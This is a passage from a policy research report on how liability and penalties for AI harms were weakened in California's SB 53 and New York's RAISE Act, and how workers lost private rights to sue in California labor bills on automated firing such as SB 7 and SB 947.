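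The list is also weak evidence of supporters' views on liability because some may have backed the bill for its computing cluster. The University of California, for example, supported SB 53, which would place the cluster within the university if possible.

For the parents' and youth groups, a campaign against a plan in Congress may have mattered more. In the spring of 2025, Congress considered stopping states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Encode AI (2025) claimed to have led five open letters against this plan, together representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan in early July, just before Wiener expanded SB 53. Encode would therefore have had a recent list of allies who cared about state AI laws. This explanation fits the timing well, but the groups did not give it as their reason for joining.

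The Transparency Coalition is the most puzzling new supporter. A year after its founders complained that SB 1047 had become too weak, it supported a bill with no damages and much smaller penalties. It may have done so because it campaigns for disclosure, which was the purpose of SB 53. It may also have supported the bill for restoring something it wanted, the state's power to fine a company for breaking its safety promises even if no one had been hurt.

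Anthropic's support also had little to do with the removal of liability. In 2024 it had asked for both liability after a catastrophe and enforcement against companies that failed to publish or follow a safety protocol. SB 53 adopted most of the enforcement but not the liability.

In its letter supporting SB 53, which the privacy committee quoted, Anthropic did not mention that the bill left out liability for harm. It praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It also said the bill would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did, and that without such a law companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Both arguments are reasonable, but they also suit a company that was already publishing its safety policy and would gain from making its rivals do the same. The letter shows that Anthropic was willing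 to support a bill without new liability for harm, but not that it had stopped wanting such liability.

None of the supporters quoted in the two committee analyses or in the press releases regretted or defended the omission of liability. The sponsors talked about transparency, whistleblowers and public computing. Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked for "legislation with real teeth" in 2024, now called greater transparency "an important step", according to Encode AI. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media called the bill's passage "a triumph for transparency and trust" in Senator Scott Wiener's press release. Supporters who wanted liability may have thought it unwise to criticise the bill before Newsom signed it. Only Wiener drew attention to the omission, and he presented it as a reason to accept the bill.

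### What businesses still objected to

Business groups still objected to SB 53 even though it left out liability for harm. In September, CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet complained that the bill covered too few developers. They argued that a small company could build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on company size. Their argument about risk is sound, but extending the strictest duties to small developers would have made the bill more expensive for startups, which CalChamber had claimed to be protecting when it fought SB 1047.

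The three groups also opposed special whistleblower rules for one industry, and feared hackers might steal the risk summaries that companies had to send to the state. CalChamber's coalition had raised a similar concern in July, comparing detailed disclosure of a developer's cybersecurity to a bank publishing the locations of its cameras. The bill already let companies protect trade secrets and security by redacting what they published, but they had to explain each redaction, and the coalition thought even the explanations revealed too much.

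Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53 outright, told the privacy committee in July that companies might "face liability or investigation" over what a model could do rather than what it had done, which is a fair description of a civil penalty. The group also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in this bill.

The objection closest to the old dispute over liability concerned altered models. In July, CalChamber's coalition asked Wiener to make clear that a developer would not be "held liable" for changes that others made to its model. In September it was still asking for a rule that a developer's duties end once an unrelated company has substantially modified the model. SB 1047 had tried to set that cutoff with thresholds for computing power and cost. SB 53 has no damages clause to which a cutoff would apply. So if someone strips the safeguards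 from a released model and uses it to hurt people, a court would have to decide under ordinary negligence law whether the original developer must pay.

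## How penalties were cut in New York's RAISE Act, and who fought over them

New York's RAISE Act never offered compensation to people hurt by AI. From the first published text, its sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, relied on civil penalties, so the dispute was mostly about what a developer could owe the state. Legislators weakened the bill twice, first before the votes in June 2025 and then in 2026 to satisfy Governor Kathy Hochul.

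### A first text that borrowed from SB 1047

Gounardes introduced the bill in March 2025, six months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and barred them from deploying a model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with little human involvement and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

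Developers also had to adopt safeguards, publish a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The attorney general could ask a court for a civil penalty and an injunction, for example to stop a release. The maximum penalty was 5 percent of the developer's total spending on computing power for its frontier models for a first violation, and 15 percent for later ones. SB 1047 had set its maximums at 10 and 30 percent of the cost of one model.

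Two other clauses, one against shifting liability to customers by contract and one against using corporate structures to avoid it, closely resembled clauses in SB 1047. The second mentioned the recovery of "damages", although nothing in the New York bill let the attorney general recover any. The drafters probably copied the word from SB 1047.

Employees were the only injured people who could have received money under the bill. If a developer punished an employee for reporting a danger, the employee would receive the penalty of up to $10,000.

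The March text didn't mention private lawsuits over violations, except to let those employees ask for an injunction. New York courts sometimes infer a right to sue from a statute that doesn't mention one, but they are reluctant when legislators have put a public official in charge of enforcement. A savings clause preserved ordinary negligence claims.

### What legislators changed before the vote

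Both houses passed a revised text on 12 June. The Senate voted 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22, according to the party totals in *RTFB*, by the AI commentator Zvi. Assembly Republicans split almost evenly, with 24 in favor.

The final New York State Senate print kept the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the attorney general's power to seek injunctions. It replaced maximum penalties set as percentages of computing costs with fixed maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. This raised the maximums for developers that had spent less than $200 million on computing power and lowered them for those that had spent more. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation would have fallen from $50 million to $10 million.

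Legislators deleted the clauses on contracts and corporate structures, the audit requirements and the whistleblower protections. They ruled out private lawsuits over violations and added that a developer could still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

Lawmakers also changed when a developer was liable for harm that another person inflicted. In March the bill required only that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". By June it required that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm, that the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and that reasonable design or security measures could have prevented or reduced it. Courts apply similar tests when a victim sues a company for negligence over someone else's crime.

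Some of the cuts match what industry had asked for. The Consumer Technology Association objected in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) that there were too few competent auditors and no agreed standards for them yet. The memorandum is dated 9 June, three days before the votes, so it may have arrived too late to matter, but other trade groups had been writing to legislators since at least May.

### Were these "sweeping liability rules"?

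The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, concentrated on liability. In a letter to Assembly leaders on 3 June, CCIA (2025) argued that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with their models. It wrote that if a mechanic alters an engine and the engine explodes, the mechanic is liable, not the engine's maker. CCIA also objected to the clause on contracts. Open-source licenses usually make users accept responsibility for how they use the software, and a developer that gives its model away has no other chance to agree terms with the people who download it.

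Two weeks later, CCIA urged Hochul to veto the bill and warned against "sweeping liability rules that punish developers for uses they can't predict or control". By then this was a poor description of the bill. CCIA still complained that New York would take away the legal protections developers use to manage risk, although legislators had already deleted the contract clause. Even in March, that clause covered only liability "arising from a violation of this article", so a license could still have dealt with other claims.

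The complaint about other people's misuse has more merit. A developer would have had to test whether criminals could misuse its model, and could have broken the law by releasing one they were likely to use for a disaster. But the state would have punished the developer for its own decision to release the model, and could have done so before anyone misused it. The June definition of critical harm also excluded harm by other people that the developer could not have foreseen or prevented, so a developer, like the engine maker in CCIA's analogy, could still have blamed someone else for that harm.

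NetChoice, another trade association, made a similar charge against the passed bill. *Veto Request*, by its policy director, Hedger (2025), complained that developers would have to predict "reasonably foreseeable" misuses and would face "massive liability based on the actions of others". But the bill used the words "reasonably foreseeable" only in the rule limiting a developer's responsibility for other people's acts. It also capped the penalty for a first violation at $10 million, for companies that had each spent more than $100 million on training.

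CCIA may have chosen the word "liability" because lawyers use it for fines as well as compensation. It also seems to have reused arguments from its earlier letter without checking them against the new text. The word probably worried more people than "penalties" would have, since only a few companies could have owed the penalties but any startup or open-source developer might fear a lawsuit. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, likewise told legislators that the bill placed liability on developers for uses they could not control.

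Neither CCIA nor NetChoice made industry's better argument, which was that a victim might use a developer's violation of the act to support an ordinary negligence claim, as with the California bills. In *Elliott v. City of New York* (2001), New York's highest court explained that violating a state statute that imposes a specific duty can count as negligence in itself. The developer would have replied that a ban on "unreasonable" risk is too general to be a specific duty. But after a $1 billion disaster, even a small increase in the chance of losing that case could have raised a developer's expected costs by more than a $10 million penalty would.

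### Parents and the lesson of social media

On 12 December 2025, more than 150 New York parents sent Hochul a letter asking her to sign the bill as passed. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of AI chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, organised the letter with ParentsTogether, a family advocacy group. Encode, a co-sponsor of both California bills, probably supported the RAISE Act, but no statement from it on the act has turned up.

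The parents told Hochul that the bill would stop a company from releasing a model that "encourages self-harm in minors" until it had fixed the problem. That claim is very hard to reconcile with the bill's definition of critical harm, which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. A lawyer could perhaps have argued that the definition covered a chatbot that led 100 children to seriously injure themselves, because New York makes it a crime to intentionally help someone commit suicide and the passed text did not require all the injuries to come from one incident. But the model also had to act with "no meaningful human intervention", which is difficult to show when each child was talking to it.

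The 2026 amendment removed even this argument, because it counts deaths and injuries only if they arise from a single incident.

The parents had a stronger argument about secrecy. They argued that social media companies had often known their products were harming young people and had done nothing, and that an AI developer could likewise hide a serious danger. Publishing safety protocols and reporting incidents would help with that. But the reports would concern possible disasters, while most of the social media harm the parents described happened to individual children.

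Other supporters also compared AI to social media. In a letter of 17 November, quoted by The Tech Oversight Project, a coalition called the bill's rules "the basic protections that we failed to enact" when social media was new. According to IAPP, the sponsors also presented the bill as a way to avoid repeating that failure. Gounardes had written an earlier law on children and social media, so he could speak from experience about both the harm and the lobbying.

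In *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, replied that "AI is not social media". It argued that AI is still developing and has more varied uses, and that rules based on hypothetical harms could block good uses in medicine and education. It added that New York could already enforce its consumer protection, civil rights and criminal laws against misuse of AI. That is true, but enforcing those laws after an injury doesn't answer the parents' complaint that companies can hide what they know beforehand.

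Bereaved parents have an obvious interest in compensation, but their letter neither asked for it nor objected to the clause ruling out private suits. It called the bill "the beginnings of a path to protection". The parents may have accepted weak terms as a first step, or may not have thought of this bill as a way to get compensation. Campaigners whose main concern was harm to children still worked hard for a bill on mass-casualty events.

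### Unions, civil-rights groups and AI safety supporters

Little is recorded about other present-harms groups. Transformer's October 2025 article *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported broad support from labor groups but named none. It also cited a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the legislation, which is some evidence of public approval but not of any particular union's views.

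In 2025 several state senators promoted the RAISE Act at an event for a package of AI bills. Representatives of the state AFL-CIO, the Public Employees Federation, Common Sense Media and two privacy groups, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, attended, according to the New York State Senate (2025). Those attending didn't necessarily support every bill, since a union or privacy group could have come for Senator Kristen Gonzalez's New York AI Act, which was also in the package.

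Labor had other priorities. The New York State AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* agenda includes a bill on biased software in hiring and promotion. Another bill would require employers with at least 100 workers to report how their use of AI would affect jobs, and would put an extra 2 percent tax on companies that use AI to replace 15 or more employees. These bills concern employers, while the RAISE Act concerns companies that train models, so the two efforts overlapped very little. There is no sign that any New York union, civil-rights group or consumer group opposed the RAISE Act.

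People worried about catastrophic risk paid more attention to the exact terms. In December, a supporter of AI safety published *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, which urged New Yorkers to defend the provisions that went beyond SB 53. The post put the ban on unreasonably risky releases first and also praised the $30 million maximum penalty. Its author regretted the loss of the audits and of the rule on corporate structures, but was unsure how much that rule would have mattered. This is one of the few cases in either state of a supporter openly regretting the loss of a liability term.

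### Hochul's California rewrite

A New York governor can threaten to veto a bill unless legislators agree to a chapter amendment. She also has some control over the timing, because legislators by custom hold a bill back until she asks for it. Hochul did not receive the RAISE Act until 9 December. According to estimates cited in the December post, she changes between one in seven and one in three bills this way.

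Both sides lobbied in the intervening months. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Bores held an AI-themed fundraiser for Hochul in October that raised $250,000, according to the *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* post, citing the New York Times.

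Hochul opened negotiations with a text that was almost word for word California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). For a while neither side would move. She then accepted several additions:

- developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, instead of 15 days, and must do so once they have good reason to believe that one has happened
- their safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, where the California wording asked only how they approach them
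- a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write further rules on reporting and publication

The sponsors did not win back the rule against releasing dangerous models. They also lost the test based on computing costs, which would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue. Transformer cited Safe Superintelligence, a startup that has no revenue but is thought to be training large models. Under the New York State Senate's amended text, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can owe the main penalties.

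| Provision | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Injunctions | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Rule against shifting liability by contract | Yes | No | No |
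| Rule against avoiding liability through corporate structure | Yes | No | No |
| Private suits over violations | No general clause | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Savings clause | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the liability terms, only the savings clause and the attorney general's power to seek some penalty lasted through all three versions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's summary, describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. That is fair about disclosure, but the bill lost its ban on dangerous releases, which was the part that limited what a developer could do.

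Suppose a developer's own tests show that a model can carry out a devastating cyberattack without human help, and the company releases it anyway. Under the June text, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release and fined the company up to $10 million, even if no attack had happened. Under the amended text, the release is a violation only if it breaks a promise in the company's framework. The company could owe $1 million if it had promised to withhold such models, but might owe nothing if it had promised only to review the risks and did so.

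The attorney general may still be able to stop some conduct under New York's Executive Law, which allows her to seek an injunction against a business that breaks the law repeatedly or persistently. The savings clause preserves that power. But she would need to show violations of the act, and releasing a dangerous model is no longer a violation in itself.

The amended act does bar a large developer from deploying a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts and pays its share of the new office's costs. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

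### The penalties against a $1 billion disaster

The table compares the maximum penalties for a hypothetical developer that spent $120 million on computing power for its only frontier model. The developer is large enough for each law to apply, it broke the relevant rules, and the resulting disaster cost $1 billion.

| Measure | First violation | Each later violation | Share of a $1 billion disaster | Could the attorney general also seek damages under the measure? |
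|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as sent to Newsom | $12 million | $36 million | 1.2% and 3.6% | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as introduced | $6 million | $18 million | 0.6% and 1.8% | No |
| RAISE Act, as passed | $10 million | $30 million | 1% and 3% | No |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.1% | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million | $3 million | 0.1% and 0.3% | No |

All of these penalties are far smaller than the $1 billion in damage at issue. For the maximum penalties to add up to that amount, a court would have to find 34 violations under the June version of the RAISE Act, 334 under the amended version, or 1,000 under SB 53.

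The gap in maximum penalties between SB 1047 and the rest would grow with the cost of training. For a $1 billion model, SB 1047 would have allowed a $100 million penalty for a first violation, while the fixed maximums would not change. The last column shows a larger difference, since damages under SB 1047 could have covered much of the loss.

The June version of the RAISE Act was tougher than SB 1047 in one respect. It would have let New York fine a developer for any breach of its safety duties, while the version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom mostly allowed fines only after harm or an imminent threat. A supporter mainly interested in prevention might have preferred a likely $10 million penalty before a disaster to a theoretical claim for $1 billion afterwards. The amendment kept penalties before harm but, as in SB 53, made them too small to matter much to the companies that could owe them.

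### How each side judged the result

The Tech Oversight Project had opposed this kind of deal. Its press release of 15 December, *ICYMI* (2025), reported that parents and young people wanted Hochul to sign the law and "Not Water It Down". Five days later the group called the signing "a key victory" and a rebuke to the technology industry's influence, without mentioning the smaller penalties or the dropped ban. An advocacy group has good reasons to claim a win, especially when opponents are spending heavily against one of the sponsors, as the group said the super PAC Leading the Future was doing against Bores.

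Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. Bores made a narrower claim, telling Route Fifty that the sponsors had "moved it beyond SB 53" and shown that California's law was only a first step. He was right about reporting deadlines, oversight and the penalty for repeat violations, but New York's approach to liability otherwise ended up roughly the same as California's.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the signed law while calling for federal legislation (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). Their support is easy to understand, since both companies already had to meet very similar requirements in California, but it is little evidence of what they would have thought of the June text. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also personally backing Leading the Future, according to the Tech Oversight Project.

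MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that legislators introduced the promised amendment the day before their 2026 session opened. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after Hochul signed it, but she did not sign the amendment until 27 March. On a literal reading, the ban on dangerous releases and the $10 million penalty were therefore law in New York for eight days.

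As of October 2026, the amended act is not yet in force, so the state cannot collect its penalties. From 1 January 2027, the new office can require developers to publish or submit more information, and developers could face another penalty for each document they fail to provide. The office cannot raise the maximum penalties itself, but it may recommend that legislators do so in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

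## Private lawsuits: absent from the frontier bills, sought in labor and civil-rights bills

None of the three frontier bills gave people injured by a model a new right to sue. SB 1047 would have left its damages claims to the attorney general, SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek its penalties, and New York legislators expressly ruled out private suits under the RAISE Act. No sponsor appears to have explained the choice, though Senator Wiener came closest in 2024, when he told legislators that victims could already sue under existing law.

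That answer works less well for many of the people unions and civil-rights groups represent, because existing law often gives them no claim. Some bills written for them included a right to sue. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored two bills on automated firing, SB 7 and SB 947, and legislators removed that right from both before the final vote.

### What a private right of action changes

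When only officials can sue, an injured person can complain but can't make them act. *SB 7* (2025), a staff summary the Office of Senate Floor Analyses prepared for the final vote, reports that the Labor Commissioner's Office, which enforces California's workplace laws, expected the bill to cost it at least $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year after that. The office would have needed more money to handle "more than a few dozen" complaints a year. If one in 100,000 of California's nearly 17 million wage and salary workers complained, it would have about 170 cases.

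With a private right of action, the injured person decides whether to sue and has to find a lawyer. The lawyer will want either a share of the damages or a law that makes a losing defendant pay the legal fees. Taxpayers no longer pay for the investigation, but they still pay for the court, which the same staff estimate costs roughly $1,000 an hour. Any damages go to the person who sued, not to the state.

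Businesses resist private suits mainly because nobody screens them. Suppose an employer sends a worker a required notice one day late. An official would probably ignore the violation, but a private lawyer might sue, and the employer might pay $20,000 to settle because winning would cost $60,000. CalChamber and its allies made this objection to SB 947 in April 2026, arguing that its record-keeping duties created "additional bases for technical violations that could trigger costly lawsuits", according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026).

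The objection is reasonable for late notices. But an official who ignores a late notice may also ignore a serious case because the office lacks staff, and the worker in that case has no other way to enforce the statute.

### Three bills on algorithmic discrimination

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose privacy committee heard both of Wiener's frontier bills, tried three times to pass a law on algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination happens when software treats people worse because of their race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic, for example by ranking women below equally qualified men.

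Her 2023 bill, AB 331, covered important decisions about jobs, housing, health care, credit and similar matters. As introduced, it would have let people who suffered actual harm sue the business that used a discriminatory tool, but not the company that built it. The bill died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

Her 2024 bill, AB 2930, at first covered a similar range of decisions, but it left enforcement to public bodies. Legislators later narrowed it to employment, and it died without a final Senate vote.

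Losing the private right to sue mattered less here than it would for other injuries, because people can already sue under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act if an employer or landlord discriminates against them. But they usually lack evidence. A rejected applicant may not know that software scored her, or that it scored women badly. AB 2930 would have required companies to assess their tools for discrimination, which could have helped address the lack of evidence even without a new right to sue.

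SEIU California and TechEquity Action, the advocacy arm of TechEquity, sponsored AB 1018, the 2025 version, and also supported SB 53. The bill put duties on both developers and users of systems that make or facilitate "consequential decisions", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018* (2025). It also appears to have relied on public enforcers. If so, TechEquity sponsored a bill with weaker enforcement than it had called for in its 2024 principles, which favored private suits.

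The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16, and it cleared two Senate committees, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reported that legislators put the bill on hold on the night of 12 September 2025, shortly after SB 7 passed.

### How workers twice lost the right to sue

SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have barred employers from disciplining or firing people solely on the basis of an automated decision system, which turns data about a person into a score, ranking or recommendation. An early text of the bill (California Legislature, *SB 7*) would have allowed lawsuits by a prosecutor or by "any worker who has suffered a violation or their representative".

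The bill at first also applied to the vendors of these systems. In that respect it resembled the frontier bills, because a company could have broken the law through what it built. Assembly amendments removed the provisions on vendors and private lawsuits, and a worker's right to appeal an automated decision. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses summary that recorded the removal of private lawsuits still included the CalChamber coalition's objection to a "new private right of action."

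Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. He objected that employers would have to give notice of "even the most innocuous tools" and that the bill restricted the use of customer ratings. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he also wanted to see first how well new state privacy regulations worked. None of these objections concerned private suits, which were no longer in the bill. As with SB 1047, legislators had weakened enforcement before the governor vetoed the bill on other grounds.

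McNerney promised to work out a new proposal with the governor's office. His 2026 bill, SB 947, dropped the advance notices but restored the private suit. Under the version the Senate privacy committee heard in April, a harmed worker or the worker's union could sue for damages, including punitive damages, and recover legal fees.

SB 947 still authorized workers to sue in mid-May, before the Senate vote, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026). So did the 4 June text described in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The amendments of 16 June removed that provision, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

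The next staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), lists the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors as the enforcers but gives no reason for the change. McNerney may have expected Newsom to object to private suits, or may have needed votes in the Assembly. If he hoped to win over business groups, he failed, as CalChamber and the Civil Justice Association of California remained opposed. Their coalition still warned of "costly litigation for even the smallest of employers", but it had used the same words before the amendment and may not have updated its letter.

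Later amendments narrowed the bill again. Earlier versions protected "workers", including independent contractors, but the final one protects only "employees". In April, the labor federation had cited Amazon Flex drivers as an example of people fired by software. Those drivers are independent contractors, so the final law probably doesn't cover them unless they can show that they are employees. The amendments also made enforcement by the Labor Commissioner optional instead of mandatory. Workers were left without their own right to sue or any guarantee that the commissioner would act for them.

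The Assembly passed SB 947 by 53 votes to 14, the Senate agreed to the changes by 28 to 10, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It takes effect in July 2027. A press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), states that the bill has no private right of action. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) says workers can sue, but the enacted text on the same page has no such provision.

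| Bill | Injury covered | Who could sue | Sponsors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 331 (2023) | Discrimination by software in jobs, housing, health care and other areas | Public attorneys, and injured people against the business using the tool | None found | Died in the Assembly |
| AB 2930 (2024) | The same at first, later only in employment | Public bodies | None found | Died in the Senate |
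| AB 1018 (2025) | Harm from automated "consequential decisions" | Apparently only public bodies | SEIU California, TechEquity Action | Put on hold in September 2025 |
| SB 7 (2025) | Automated discipline, firing and other workplace decisions | At first officials and workers, later only officials | California Federation of Labor Unions | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 947 (2026) | Mainly automated discipline and firing | Until June officials and workers, later only officials | California Federation of Labor Unions | Newsom signed it |

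Workers may still have one indirect way to sue. California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties under the Labor Code, which now includes SB 947. Lawyers differ on how certain this is. National Law Review's *California Now Requires Human Review of AI Firing Decisions* (2026) states that employees may bring such suits, while its *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) warns employers only that workers may attempt them. The penalties would be $500 per violation, and most of the money would go to the state.

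Newsom accepted private lawsuits in at least one AI bill. On the same day, he signed AB 1883, which restricts workplace surveillance and gives employees a private right of action, according to National Law Review's *Four New California Laws Reshape the Rules for Workplace AI* (2026). This makes it harder to argue that SB 947 had to drop its private right of action to get his signature, although he may have been more worried about lawsuits over firings than over cameras in bathrooms.

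The labor federation clearly wanted workers to be able to sue, since both of its bills originally included that right, and the second brought it back after it was removed from the first. A sponsor usually helps to write its bill, so this is better evidence of its views than a listing among a bill's supporters. But the letters that committee staff quoted argue for human oversight and don't mention lawsuits. When Newsom signed SB 947, the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, praised him for showing the country "how we can begin to put guardrails on AI at work", according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). Like the sponsors of the frontier bills, she celebrated the law without publicly regretting what had been removed from it.

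### A fired worker and a town without water

The Senate privacy committee's staff illustrated the need for SB 947 with the case of a Mr. Diallo, who worked in a Los Angeles skyscraper. His manager had been laid off and had not renewed Diallo's contract in the company's new computer system. The system then classified him as a former employee, closed his accounts and sent security an order to escort him out. His bosses took three weeks to find the cause, and he lost three weeks' pay.

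SB 947 might not have helped him. A recruiter managed his contract, so he may not have counted as the company's employee. The law also covers only systems based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, and a chain of automatic orders triggered by a missing contract renewal may not qualify.

A clearer case is that of a warehouse worker who earns $1,000 a week. Productivity software records the time her scanner was broken as idle time and recommends firing her. Her manager fires her without checking, and the company never tells her that software was involved. She finds a new job after twelve weeks, having lost $12,000 in wages.

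She would most naturally sue her employer, because it chose to rely on the software. But ordinary law gives her very little recourse. Most employment in California is at will, so an employer can fire someone for a mistaken reason, or for none, unless a contract or a statute forbids it. A savings clause like the ones in the frontier bills would be almost useless to her, because it only preserves existing claims and she has none.

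Under the June 4 version of SB 947, she could have sued for her $12,000 and her legal fees. Without the fees, a lawyer working for a third of the damages would earn only $4,000. Under the final law, the Labor Commissioner might find two violations, the missing human review and the missing notice, and impose penalties of $1,000. National Law Review concludes that employees can't seek damages for lost wages or emotional distress. The law still contains the phrase "any such action for damages", apparently left over from the version that let workers sue, so a prosecutor might try to recover her wages for her. That argument would be uncertain, and she couldn't force the prosecutor to make it.

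SB 947 makes a violation fairly easy to prove, and nobody has to explain how the software reached its result. Once the commissioner or a prosecutor shows that the employer used software to fire a worker, the employer must show that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules on review and notice.

However, the review requirement became much weaker. Earlier versions required an independent investigation, but the final law lets a person corroborate the decision with the same data that the software used. If the manager had confirmed the firing after seeing long gaps in the broken scanner's log, the employer might have complied with the law.

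She can be compared with the dialysis patient's family and the bottling plant in the water case at the start of this report. The gang that shut off the town's water is unlikely to be found or to have the money to pay, so the family and the plant would seek damages from the developer, which had skipped a test it had promised to run.

The patient's family can already sue for negligence, where the main difficulty is proving causation. A right to sue over the broken promise would not remove that difficulty, because a court would normally still ask whether the violation had caused the death. The damages are also large enough to attract a lawyer without a special rule on fees.

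The bottling plant would have more to gain from a new right to sue, because legislators could have written it to cover the plant's lost business, which negligence law probably would not cover.

The two cases also differ in timing. Nobody in the town could have sued for damages before the attack, so groups trying to prevent such an attack needed officials who could act on the skipped test itself. They could also expect officials to monitor a handful of frontier developers, while no state office could watch every employer in California. An organisation could therefore reasonably want public enforcement in a frontier bill and private suits in a labor bill.

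### Did catastrophic-risk groups support the labor bills?

SEIU California, TechEquity and the labor federation all supported SB 53, but no catastrophic-risk group was listed as a supporter of the labor bills SB 7 and SB 947. The lists named 55 supporters for SB 7 in September 2025 and 31 for SB 947 in May 2026. Neither included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode or Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047.

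The absence of Encode and Economic Security California Action is more interesting than the Center for AI Safety's. Both groups had worked on present harms, so a bill on automated firing would have fit their interests, and they had worked with some of the bill's supporters on SB 53.

These lists can miss supporters, however. The June 2026 analysis of SB 947 lists only five, but it also quotes a letter from a coalition that included two unlisted groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and TechEquity Action. A catastrophic-risk group could have signed a similar letter without appearing on a list. The lists also cover only two of the five bills discussed here. They are decent evidence that these groups were not prominent supporters of the labor federation's bills, but not that the groups refused to help.

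Some present-harms groups supported both kinds of bill, and others were more selective. Oakland Privacy supported SB 53 and SB 947. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported SB 947 but was not listed on SB 53. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, supported SB 7 but was not on the lists for either California frontier bill. It was also not on the April or May lists for SB 947, when that bill still included a right to sue, so that right may not explain which bills the group supported.

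The opponents overlapped much more. CalChamber, TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047, SB 7 and SB 947, and the Flasher Barricade Association opposed both SB 1047 and SB 7. Many of the other opponents of the labor bills, such as hospitals, farmers, school administrators and counties, had no obvious reason to care about frontier developers. They opposed the bills as employers, so advocates for workers faced broader opposition than Wiener did with SB 53.

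### A division of work, or competition?

The two constituencies may have deliberately divided the work, with catastrophic-risk groups dealing with model developers and present-harms groups dealing with the employers and other businesses that use AI, but no letter, testimony or interview has turned up in which they agreed to do so. SEIU California and TechEquity Action fit this explanation best, since they sponsored AB 1018 in the same year that they supported SB 53. Wiener had also answered critics of SB 1047 by pointing to other bills on discrimination and deepfakes. But if the arrangement was deliberate, it is puzzling that support went only one way, because signing a letter for SB 947 would have taken the catastrophic-risk groups very little effort.

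The other reading is that the bills competed for legislators' time and the governor's signature. The end of the 2025 session gives this some support. SB 7 passed on 12 September, legislators put AB 1018 on hold that night, and SB 53 got its final vote the next day. Newsom then signed SB 53 and, two weeks later, vetoed SB 7. If he was willing to accept only a limited amount of AI regulation in a year, signing SB 53 might have made him less willing to sign SB 7.

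But the timing fits other explanations at least as well. If AB 1018 lost out to another bill that night, that bill was more likely SB 7, because both would have regulated how employers use automated decisions. Present-harms groups backed both bills. Newsom's veto message for SB 7 compared it with forthcoming privacy regulations, not with SB 53. In 2026 he signed 13 AI bills together, according to TechRadar, including four that the labor federation welcomed, so he had no fixed limit of one or two AI bills at a time.

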